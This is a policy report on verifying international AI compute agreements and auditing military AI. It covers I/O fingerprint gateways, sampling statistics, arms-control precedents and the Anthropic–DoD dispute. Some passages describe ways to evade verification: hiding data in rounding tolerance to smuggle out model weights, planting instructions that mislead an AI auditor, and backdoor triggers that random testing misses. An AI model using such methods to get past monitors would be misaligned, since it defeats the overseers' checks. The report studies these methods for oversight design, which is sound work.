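In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues distinguish between uses of compute that the owner has declared and those it has not. For declared work, the verifier must confirm that a model and its outputs came from the data and code the owner named, and that both the model and outputs have the properties the rules require. To check for undeclared work, the verifier must account for all the time on the known chips and rule out hidden data centers.

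They intend their methods for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, such as the hypothetical site's 145-day training run. They describe six largely independent layers of verification and think any one, fully implemented, could verify compliance.

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A log of what each chip ran | A rival may not trust the chipmaker |
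| Recorders on network cables | Whether data traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for the site's activity | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations that staff know about | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
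| Intelligence agencies | Whatever they can collect | Other countries can't easily check it |

Power meters are the simplest example. If the site draws 30 megawatts and its declared work should need only 24, the verifier should ask what used the other six. The site could be hiding a training run, or the estimate may be poor.

Baker and colleagues think determined cheats could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers could start sooner, but secrecy weakens them. Few people know about a special access program (SAP), and they can't lawfully describe it to a foreign inspector. *Article X* of If Anyone Builds It's draft AI treaty would protect officials and contractors who reported concealed chips or undeclared data centers to an international body. Unless Congress changed American law, an official who included classified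 details in a report could still face prosecution.

### Recording what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would record a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a cluster. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds a way to check those records later. MIRI staff have proposed a treaty to halt work toward superintelligent AI.

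The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the data. Changing any of the data changes the hash, so an owner who hands over a hash today can't substitute different data next year. Nobody can feasibly work backward from the hash to the data.

Suppose a logistics officer asks a model which depots are short of fuel. The system would handle the question as follows:

1. The question enters the cluster through the gateway, which is the only connection to the outside, and the answer leaves the same way.
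2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can signal through their timing.
3. The gateway hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter in the optical cable gives the owner an identical copy, so the owner can confirm that nothing else got out.
4. The owner keeps the question and answer, along with a record of the model, software and settings that produced them.
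5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner must load the matching data into an isolated set of computers at the site.
6. The owner, the verifier and a third party each have their own computers there. Each set confirms that the data match the hashes, runs the model again, compares the answers and checks the work against the rules.
7. If the computers agree, they release a very short result, such as a list of the hashes they checked.

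An owner who can't produce the data fails the check. If the second run gives a different answer, the owner may have lied about the work, or there may have been a technical fault. If the three sets of computers produce different results, no result leaves the site and people have to investigate.

The design does not require either side to trust the other's chips. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both rivals could trust, and failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. The splitter is easier to trust because it can be just two glass fibers fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope.

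The gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret work out, but it would not stop the owner from running that work. This protection is weaker in a classified building, where the people who want the results may work in the same building as the machines. The recorded boundary would therefore have to surround only the machines, with every user outside it. Training also produces much less traffic at that boundary than answering questions does. To monitor training, Cankaya would either put the whole training cluster inside one boundary or add recorders to the much faster cables between the machines.

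Even ordinary answers can carry hidden data. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their work, so a verifier who re-runs a question may have to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word fragment a model produces at each step. With 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, the owner could then smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At the same rate per chip, this would take about 23 days at the hypothetical site. Recording the settings in enough detail to reproduce each answer exactly would remove most of the room to hide data.

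### How many checks are enough

The verifier can check a small sample of the work, as an auditor does when looking for missing serial numbers. If 1% of the work is undeclared, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one instance. The number of checks needed hardly depends on how much work the site does, and depends much more on how small a violation the verifier wants to catch. If only 0.1% of the work were undeclared, the verifier would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance of catching it.

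If the hypothetical data center secretly used 1% of its capacity for training, it would complete 10^24 operations in 145 days. That is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, but it would reach the limit in the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

The 95% figure assumes that every check of an undeclared job exposes it. If half of those checks missed it, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of finding the job. The figure also assumes that the sample is drawn from all the chips. If the secret job ran on 200 accelerators connected by a cable that bypassed the recorder, the chance would be zero however many hashes the verifier checked. Inspectors would still need to count the chips and trace the cables.

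False alarms are also a problem. If a technical fault spoiled one honest check in every thousand, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, but cheats could easily blame technical faults if the verifier excused them all. Cankaya suggests testing the system beforehand to learn its usual faults and agreeing on how to investigate alarms.

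### What researchers have built

| Part | Tested so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recording gateway | A software simulation at about 39 megabits per second | Hardware for cables about 2,500 times faster |
| Removal of hidden messages | A reprogrammed network switch at 100 gigabits per second | A version that rivals could both accept |
| Exact re-running | An emulator, tested on a small language model | A fast version for the largest models |
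| Mathematical proof of the work | Proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters | Exact, affordable proofs for frontier models |
| Automated judgment of the work | A demonstration that told training from inference | Resistance to deliberate deception |

In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That would be a small fraction of the cost of a $1 billion data center, but the demonstration would fall far short of a device that could withstand a foreign intelligence service. Both designs also assume that guards and sensors can stop the owner from communicating with the machines by radio or through the power lines.

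The mathematical proofs in the table are zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove a statement about data without revealing the data, so nobody else's computer would have to handle the secret work. In one test Cankaya describes, a single GPU took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed a text of 2,048 tokens. At that speed, the GPU could complete 300 proofs in just under three days. But the standard methods reveal the model's architecture and don't reproduce the chips' rounding exactly.

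Some recent chips can run code that two parties have both reviewed, on data that each keeps secret from the other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this protection would hold against every government. The experts it consulted gave estimates for hardware that could verify compute between states, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility."

### A cleared American verifier

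A classified network suits parts of this design. The recorder needs a cluster with no unmonitored connections, and classified networks already restrict outside connections. DoD also plans to accredit the AI Arsenal's data centers as secure intelligence facilities, which must control entry and limit stray signals. Cankaya considers existing shielding too slow to produce for mass use in commercial data centers, but DoD could more easily justify it for a few sites.

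The difficult decisions concern who controls each part of the system.

| Decision | Cleared American verifier | Foreign verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the recorder | A US agency outside the program | Both governments, with checks on each other's devices |
| Who holds the hashes | That agency, on a classified system | Both governments |
| Who holds the original data | The program | The program |
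| Who re-runs the work | Cleared staff on separate servers | Computers from both governments and a third party |
| What the verifier learns | Whatever its access allows | Little more than pass or fail |

A cleared American verifier, such as a team from the inspector general's office, would not need most of the elaborate hardware. Both sides already trust some of the same American suppliers, and staff could re-run 300 jobs without taking anything out of the building. DoD certifies commercial equipment that captures network traffic. Until May 2026, White House rules required civilian agencies at the highest level of security logging to keep full copies of their traffic for 72 hours. An audit of a training run would need months of records, but it would extend the existing practice of capturing traffic.

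An agency outside the program should control the recorder, because a program manager who controlled it could switch it off. If the recorder numbered its hashes, the verifier could at least tell if any were missing. The Secretary of Defense could still prohibit an inspector general from examining the data, though Congress would then receive a notice.

Keeping the original data creates a new risk, because an archive of every question a secret program has asked its AI would be very valuable to a spy. It would also gather in one place material that need-to-know rules normally keep apart. DoD could reduce the risk by encrypting the archive so that neither the program nor the verifier could open it alone, and by deleting records after each audit.

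Re-running the work may also require a company's consent. In May 2026 DoD announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy frontier AI on its classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). To repeat an answer, the verifier needs both the company's model and DoD's questions, and each owner has secrets to protect from the other. DoD could get the company's consent in advance by requiring audit rights in the contract.

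A verifier can confirm fairly mechanically that a site ran an approved model, by comparing the model's hash with that of the approved version. Deciding whether the site used the model for a forbidden purpose takes judgment. Cankaya describes a system in which an AI auditor reads private files and can return only "true," "false," "unsure" or "error." This would limit how many people saw the files, but someone could hide instructions in the files to mislead the auditor.

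### A foreign verifier

Computers built by a rival government would have to process American secrets inside an American facility, yet very little information could leave. A computer can be programmed to leak one bit by failing a check, and twenty such leaks would be enough to single out one target from a list of a million. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides investigate if faults exceed a set limit.

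The number of hashes could also reveal military activity. If it tripled one week, a rival might guess that DoD was preparing an operation. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, raises a similar concern in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). A series of harmless-looking reports could show how quickly a country can mobilize its compute or how often its chips fail, especially when a rival combines the reports with satellite images. DoD could hide changes in activity by sending dummy traffic at a constant rate, but it would have to account for that traffic in the checks.

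Two governments could instead build and guard a neutral data center together, an option that the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions for highly sensitive work. This might suit safety tests of a finished model, but it seems very unlikely that either military would run its war plans there.

If monitoring leaves too much doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the owner turn off the chips while inspectors check that they stay off, which is much easier to verify than what a working chip is doing. But their analysis covers technical feasibility, not sovereignty. A military that relied on the chips would be least willing to turn them off during a crisis.

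### How arms control has protected secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, including a military base. The host can respond with managed access, which allows it to cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers and limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. The host may also let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of opening every one. If it withholds something, it must try to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

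In 2023, inspectors finished verifying the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles that members had declared. The treaty has been less effective against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so managed access has been little tested against a host that was hiding something. The US law implementing the treaty also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

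Managed access would work well for counting chips, since staff could cover screens and labels while inspectors looked at the racks, but less well for checking what the chips ran. A chemist can test for a banned molecule and learn almost nothing else, but forbidden and permitted AI work can use the same chips, software and electricity.

When a treaty exempts a military use, material that could be used in weapons can go unchecked, as nuclear safeguards show. Most countries that have given up nuclear weapons must report the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and watch the facilities, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains. But the standard agreement lets a country withdraw uranium from these checks to fuel a submarine, because the treaty behind it bans nuclear weapons but not naval reactors. A submarine reactor can hold hundreds of kilograms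 of highly enriched uranium, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in such material as its benchmark for a bomb.

The gap made it easier for countries with naval ambitions to accept the treaty, and it would let them protect their reactor designs. But no country had used it by the early 2020s, when Australia and Brazil began talks with the IAEA about fuel for planned submarines, so the precedent is less reassuring than its long history suggests. Exempt AI chips would also be harder to check than submarine fuel. Inspectors can measure uranium before it goes into a submarine and after it comes out, and turning it into a bomb takes work that they might detect. Chips could switch from running a model to training one within minutes, and the switch would leave no material for inspectors to measure.

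Checks of nuclear warheads come closest to what Cankaya proposes. One system, called CIVET, analyzes radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passed. In 2014 Alexander Glaser and two colleagues proposed a zero-knowledge method that never records the secret reading. If a genuine warhead would let 600 neutrons reach a detector, for example, the host secretly loads 400 counts beforehand. A genuine warhead then brings the total to 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about its design. A fake that let through 700 neutrons would produce 1,100. The inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on a known warhead and which on the one they are testing, so the host can't prepare special detectors for a fake.

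In 2016, physicists used metal blocks to test a way of verifying nuclear warheads without revealing their design, but no treaty has used it. The method needs a genuine warhead for comparison. A similar check could show that a classified network was running the same model that evaluators had approved, but it wouldn't work for a new training run, which has no approved original to match.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an older example of a narrow physical test. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike, but the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement can reveal an AI system's harmful behavior in advance. This objection is serious for treaties about how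 military AI behaves, but less serious for treaties about compute, because inspectors can measure the chips and electricity it uses.

Better instruments may not be enough to produce an agreement. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that these numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not the science of detecting explosions. He fears a cycle in which a country limits access to protect its secrets, its rival becomes less certain and demands more access, and the first country grows more worried about spying. The cycle is plausible for secret data centers but not inevitable, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in the 1987 INF Treaty.

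### Proposals for military AI

Governments have agreed on very little about military AI. At a February 2026 summit in Spain, officials from 85 countries considered a non-binding declaration on the subject, but neither the United States nor China signed it, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had suggested an official dialogue between the two countries on military AI, building on their November 2024 agreement about AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

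Researchers have proposed much more, and they disagree about what to monitor:

- Fujimoto and Benz would monitor only military AI. Inspectors would track how much compute each country used for it, much as they track nuclear material, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.
- Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare training runs above a set size in advance and let monitors check them. It would give warning of large runs without limiting them.
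- Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. No one could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility.
- A September article in AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, favors a treaty on autonomous weapons among willing countries, even if the largest military powers stay out at first.

Harack and colleagues think that governments could verify rules for AI data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI in weapons face severe political obstacles. The hypothetical military data center falls between these two categories, because it is physically like other AI data centers but faces the same political obstacles as AI in weapons.

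NIPP, an American defense think tank, rejects the arms control model altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that countries compete over chips, energy and skilled people, whereas arms control treaties were designed to count and cap weapons. But Daley's proposal requires only that both countries want to avoid surprise, and it leaves them free to compete.

An agreement could also protect each country's ability to observe the other for itself. A June 2026 article in AMC Insights found ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with a rival's satellites and similar monitoring, all in bilateral treaties. A similar clause for AI could bar both sides from disguising data centers or their power supplies. It would not require foreign inspectors on bases, but DoD would have to give up some of the concealment that bases provide.

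### Whether to exempt the military

*Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* describes the Council of Europe's AI convention, which allows exceptions for national security and does not cover military uses. Domestic AI laws often make similar exceptions. People disagree about whether a treaty to limit dangerous AI could allow such exceptions and still work.

Supporters of an exemption can argue that governments won't sign without one. Private companies develop most frontier models, and DoD buys from them, so a treaty that covered only companies would still cover many of the models on classified networks. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) similarly describes an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. These uses would be hard to separate if companies trained models for both kinds of customer on the same chips.

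Opponents of an exemption reply, as they do in the debate over domestic laws, that the danger does not depend on who owns the model. An exemption would also give each country somewhere to move forbidden work. Scher and colleagues argue that if monitoring covered only the chips that countries volunteered, the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. An exemption would let both hide chips legally. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement must control any capacity large enough to break it.

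The harm from a military exemption depends on the treaty's purpose. If the treaty only required companies to test models before selling them, it would keep most of its benefits. If it banned training runs above 10^24 operations, the hypothetical data center alone could exceed the limit in about 35 hours. In a warning agreement like the one Daley examines, an exemption would exclude the training runs that rivals most want to know about.

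A limited exemption might be easier to defend. Each military could keep a fixed number of chips, which inspectors would count through managed access without checking what they ran. If the allowance were 1,000 chips of the kind at the hypothetical site, they would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations but only 29 days to perform 10^24. That allowance could therefore fit a treaty with a high threshold but not MIRI's.

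A single allowance would have to cover all of a country's exempt sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training may let small clusters combine for a large run. The allowance would also have to shrink over time, because Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an allowance of 1,000 chips would have to fall to about 110 after two years to keep the same capabilities out of reach.

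## Auditing the AI systems themselves

Inspectors could confirm that the hypothetical data center holds 20,000 accelerators and runs an approved model without learning whether the model works or whether DoD uses it lawfully. Suppose the model searches satellite images for missile launchers and sends possible targets to analysts. If it mistook one fuel truck in ten for a launcher, these errors would not appear in the ledger, the chip count or the power readings. An auditor would have to test the model to find them and examine how analysts handled its results to learn whether they caught the mistakes.

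### What an AI audit needs

| What the auditor needs | Why it matters | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version in use | Results for one version may not hold for the next | DoD tests the standard model but uses an adapted one |
| Written requirements | Without a pass mark, no result counts as a failure | The contract asks only for "AI support" |
| Test data the vendor has not seen | A vendor could train its model on the test | The vendor supplies the images |
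| Logs of use | Tests don't show what users asked the model to do | The program deletes the logs |
| Independence from the program | Program managers want to deploy their system | The tester and the manager have the same boss |

To audit a version of an AI system, the auditor needs the model itself, its filters, its standing instructions and a list of the tools it can use. Changing only the filter can change whether the model refuses a request.

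OMB's guidance on buying AI sets a good standard for test data. Agencies should withhold the data from the vendor and make it as similar as possible to what the system will handle in real use, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The guidance does not cover national security systems, but a classified program could adopt the same rule.

The auditor also needs enough data. Suppose the requirement is that the model mislabel no more than one image in 1,000. If its true error rate were exactly that, the chance that it would label 3,000 random images without a mistake would be

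0.999^3000 = 5%.

A perfect score on 3,000 images would therefore be good evidence that the model met the requirement. If an expert needed five minutes to prepare and check each image, the test would take 250 hours, or about three weeks for two people. A general-purpose model with 50 military uses might need 50 such tests, or 12,500 hours of work. Software can do much of the grading, but someone has to check the software.

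Even a perfect score applies only to images like the ones in the test. Federal disaster officials told GAO that a model for assessing storm damage had trouble distinguishing types of dwellings. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions that looked different from its training images. A launcher detector trained on desert images could also be less accurate in a forest.

Testing an AI system's accuracy can't establish whether an agency uses it lawfully. The agency could use the same image model to find missile launchers abroad or to track protesters at home, and an auditor would need the logs to tell which it had done.

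### Who tests military AI now

Program offices and their contractors usually do the first tests. For commercial models, cloud companies and DoD also test each new version before approving it for operations. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes this process for Anthropic's model, Claude. Testers give Claude prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behavior with earlier results and human answers. Anthropic responds to DoD's feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

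Each military service also has a test agency, separate from its program offices, that tries out equipment under realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work for the largest programs. By law, the director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, sends Congress a yearly report and can see any DoD records the job requires. Major weapons normally can't enter full production until the director has assessed them. But a commercial model on a classified network may never be classed as a major program, so DoD could deploy it without this assessment.

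In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the director's office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous government staff, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office must now carry out the same legal duties with fewer people.

The time for testing may also shrink. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy set a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. To finish the 12,500 hours of tests in that time, DoD would need about 75 people working full time, more than work in the director's office.

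The chief digital and AI office provides guidance and tools for testing AI, but it also buys AI and encourages its use. It reported to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when DoD placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael also negotiates contract terms with AI companies. An official who wants to deploy new models quickly has little reason to welcome a test result that delays them.

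Certain autonomous weapons need an additional review. The January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve them before formal development and again before fielding. Michael's position makes him one of three officials in the first review. The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force and that the weapon has been tested in realistic conditions.

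Many military uses of AI don't need this review. It generally does not apply to weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, and the Deputy Secretary can waive it in urgent cases. A model that suggests targets to analysts is not itself a weapon, although its mistakes could lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle.

In a special access program, the people who knew most about testing AI might not have access.

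### What the published audits examined

The earliest of the main audits, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), examined whether the Maven team and two Army organizations had monitored the project's contracts as federal purchasing rules and DoD policy required. Defense One (2022) lists three contracts with the company ECS Federal and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University, while MeriTalk counts four contracts besides the agreement.

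The evaluators concluded that officials had monitored the work successfully but that the Maven team had not written down how it did so. They warned that oversight could lapse as the project grew and staff changed. According to C4ISRNET, they recommended that the team document its procedures before handing over the project. They also asked DoD's acquisition office to consider whether other programs should use the same methods.

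Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which now runs Maven, told GAO that DoD first funded the program without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Without clear requirements in the contracts, officials could not hold vendors accountable for what they delivered each week. NGA has been adding performance requirements to later contracts.

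Both accounts could be correct. An official can monitor a contract exactly as the rules require and still have little to enforce if the contract doesn't state how accurate the model must be. The 2022 evaluation was therefore useful evidence about contract management but very weak evidence about whether Maven's models worked.

The inspectors general of DoD and NGA followed with their joint evaluation of Maven in February 2026, and GAO's review two months later covered more programs. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, along with 44 related contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the purchases were DoD's:

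- Maven, which finds possible targets in images for people to assess
- Cyclops, which improves targeting for a new Army combat vehicle
- Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure and test services
- NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot for staff across the department.

DoD officials helped GAO choose these four from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Auditors with clearances can therefore start from information the public doesn't have, though GAO doesn't say whether the list included special access programs. The sample was small and chosen for variety, so it doesn't represent all of DoD's AI work.

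Officials at every agency GAO interviewed had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after buying it. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops federal technical standards, said no well-defined, universal tests exist because AI services vary so much. Maven's managers dealt with this partly by giving several vendors small contracts and testing their products before making larger purchases. This is sensible because DoD can still decline the larger purchase if a model performs badly.

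DoD did not require its staff to record such lessons, so another program could easily repeat Maven's early mistakes. GAO recommended that DoD require staff to collect them, including good contract clauses, and DoD agreed.

The type of agreement can also affect a later audit. In July 2025 DoD gave four leading AI companies agreements worth up to $200 million each, using a legal authority that avoids most normal purchasing rules. These agreements can attract companies that don't usually work with the government, but they don't automatically include all the usual oversight clauses, so contracting officials must decide which to add. If they don't require access to the model's logs, an auditor may have trouble getting it later.

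GAO drew its evidence from contracts, program documents and interviews. It did not run the models or report their error rates, so its review can't show whether any of the four DoD systems is accurate.

### What a company can see on a classified network

Once a model runs on a classified network, its developer may see almost nothing of what it does. This would make it hard for the developer to audit the model, despite knowing it better than anyone else.

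The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what Anthropic can see and control in Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores, and the tool can't block anything. Once DoD or a contractor has installed the model, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down. Anthropic's contract terms forbade certain uses, but the company couldn't enforce them by technical means or directly observe what DoD was doing.

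OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a much larger role for the vendor. OpenAI runs the safety filters itself and provides the model only through a cloud service, so DoD can't install it in a drone. It also sends engineers with security clearances to help users and keeps cleared safety researchers involved. OpenAI says this will let it "independently verify" that DoD stays within its three limits, which prohibit using the model for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

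The contract extracts OpenAI has published are less specific. They allow "all lawful purposes" but bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or DoD policy requires human control. They also bar deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. But the extracts don't give OpenAI a right to see particular logs or specify what its researchers may do if they find a violation. OpenAI says it could end the contract, which would be a drastic response to a single suspicious prompt. The agreement also excludes DoD's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement.

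Google has less control. Its April 2026 agreement lets DoD send requests to its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose," according to The Next Web. The contract says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

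Google defends the arrangement as a responsible way to support national security. Alex Turner, a researcher at its DeepMind unit, criticized the company for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions."

Less is known about xAI's contract. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's, but quotes no contract language on monitoring or cleared staff.

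| Company | Limits on use | Safety filters | What the company can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | A monitor that could not block requests | No prompts or risk scores |
| OpenAI | Lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance and weapons | OpenAI controls them | Enough to verify its limits, by its own account |
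| Google | Lawful purposes, with a statement about unsuitable uses | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Not public |
| xAI | Reportedly similar to Google's | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI's arrangement is the most promising of these for an auditor, because people outside the program would run the filters and could notice a pattern of forbidden requests. But OpenAI earns money from the contract it would be checking. Its cleared staff also couldn't lawfully publish what they found, though they could take it to an inspector general. A vendor's monitoring is therefore more useful as evidence for a government auditor than as a replacement for one.

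### The dispute between Anthropic and DoD

In fall 2025, DoD and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, DoD's internal AI platform. DoD wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued Claude was not reliable enough to use in autonomous weapons. He also thought existing law had not been written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

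Hegseth's January strategy then required "any lawful use" terms in every DoD contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that DoD would label Anthropic a supply chain risk. DoD formally applied the label in early March.

Michael gave DoD's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors." He also objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that the company's leaders had said at a December meeting that DoD would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans.

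Two courts have reached opposite conclusions under different laws. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The court found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. It noted that Anthropic had no access to the deployed model. DoD had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

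On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld DoD's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the two judges in the majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude presented a security risk. They noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In their view, DoD acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI regulation.

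Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Until it does, the appeals ruling keeps the exclusion under the 2018 law in place.

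DoD has a strong argument that it should not depend on a supplier whose terms might prevent a lawful operation. In America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." The California court also accepted that DoD may choose its own vendors. But DoD could have declined to buy Claude without labeling Anthropic a security risk. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing DoD's demands.

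The dispute raises the more general question of whether DoD's own tests can find hidden biases or changes in a model's behavior. The government's official record contained no discussion of why testing before deployment would fail to find them. If the tests can find them, Anthropic posed less danger than Michael suggested, and if they can't, DoD has the same problem with every other supplier. Some kinds of sabotage would be very hard to find, since 3,000 random prompts are unlikely to include the secret phrase that triggers a backdoor.

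The case may also discourage vendors from asking questions. In his memo, Michael faulted Anthropic because its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He said in court that he was referring to a comment an Anthropic executive made to another software company. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told DoD before the ban that the company had no objection. An engineer at another company who noticed a strange pattern of prompts might now hesitate to mention it.

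DoD could let vendors help with audits without giving them a veto over operations. For example, a contract could let cleared company staff examine a random sample of last month's logs and report possible violations to the inspector general. The staff could not stop an operation, and commanders would not need their permission.

### Signs that an audit checked only paperwork

An audit of a classified AI program may be thorough even if the public never sees it. But a cleared reader should be suspicious if:

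- the auditors interviewed officials and read documents but never ran the model or examined its logs
- the report doesn't identify the version tested, or the program has since replaced it
- the vendor chose the test data or saw it in advance
- no possible test result would have stopped or delayed deployment
- the overseer treated a plan to fix a problem as proof that someone had fixed it.

GAO's follow-up to its 2022 review includes two examples of the last problem in addition to the plan for DoD's AI inventory. GAO had recommended that DoD set performance measures for AI, and it closed the recommendation after DoD issued a strategy that promised to establish such measures and guidance on how to do so. GAO had also recommended a plan for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. DoD wrote the plan but later stopped supporting the platform and adopted alternatives.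 GAO counts that recommendation as implemented too.

DoD may well have had good reasons to drop the platform, but the word "implemented" alone does not show whether any military AI system improved. A better sign is a report that describes specific failures, how often the model failed and what the program changed as a result.

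## Whether Congress can use what it is told

Suppose DoD includes the hypothetical data center in its yearly report on special access programs (SAPs), and the report reaches Congress on time. About 200 people there could read it, or about 20 if the Secretary of Defense had waived normal reporting. Few of them could check a claim about AI, and staff who have the expertise might not have access to the report.

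### Who may read the report

The Department of Defense instruction on SAPs gives members of the defense committees access to every SAP in their committee's jurisdiction, except waived ones. Members of the intelligence committees can see only the SAPs that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has designated as intelligence-related. Other members of Congress need approval from the director of the SAP central office, who first consults the senior defense committee members in the requesting member's chamber. If one of those committee members objects, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides.

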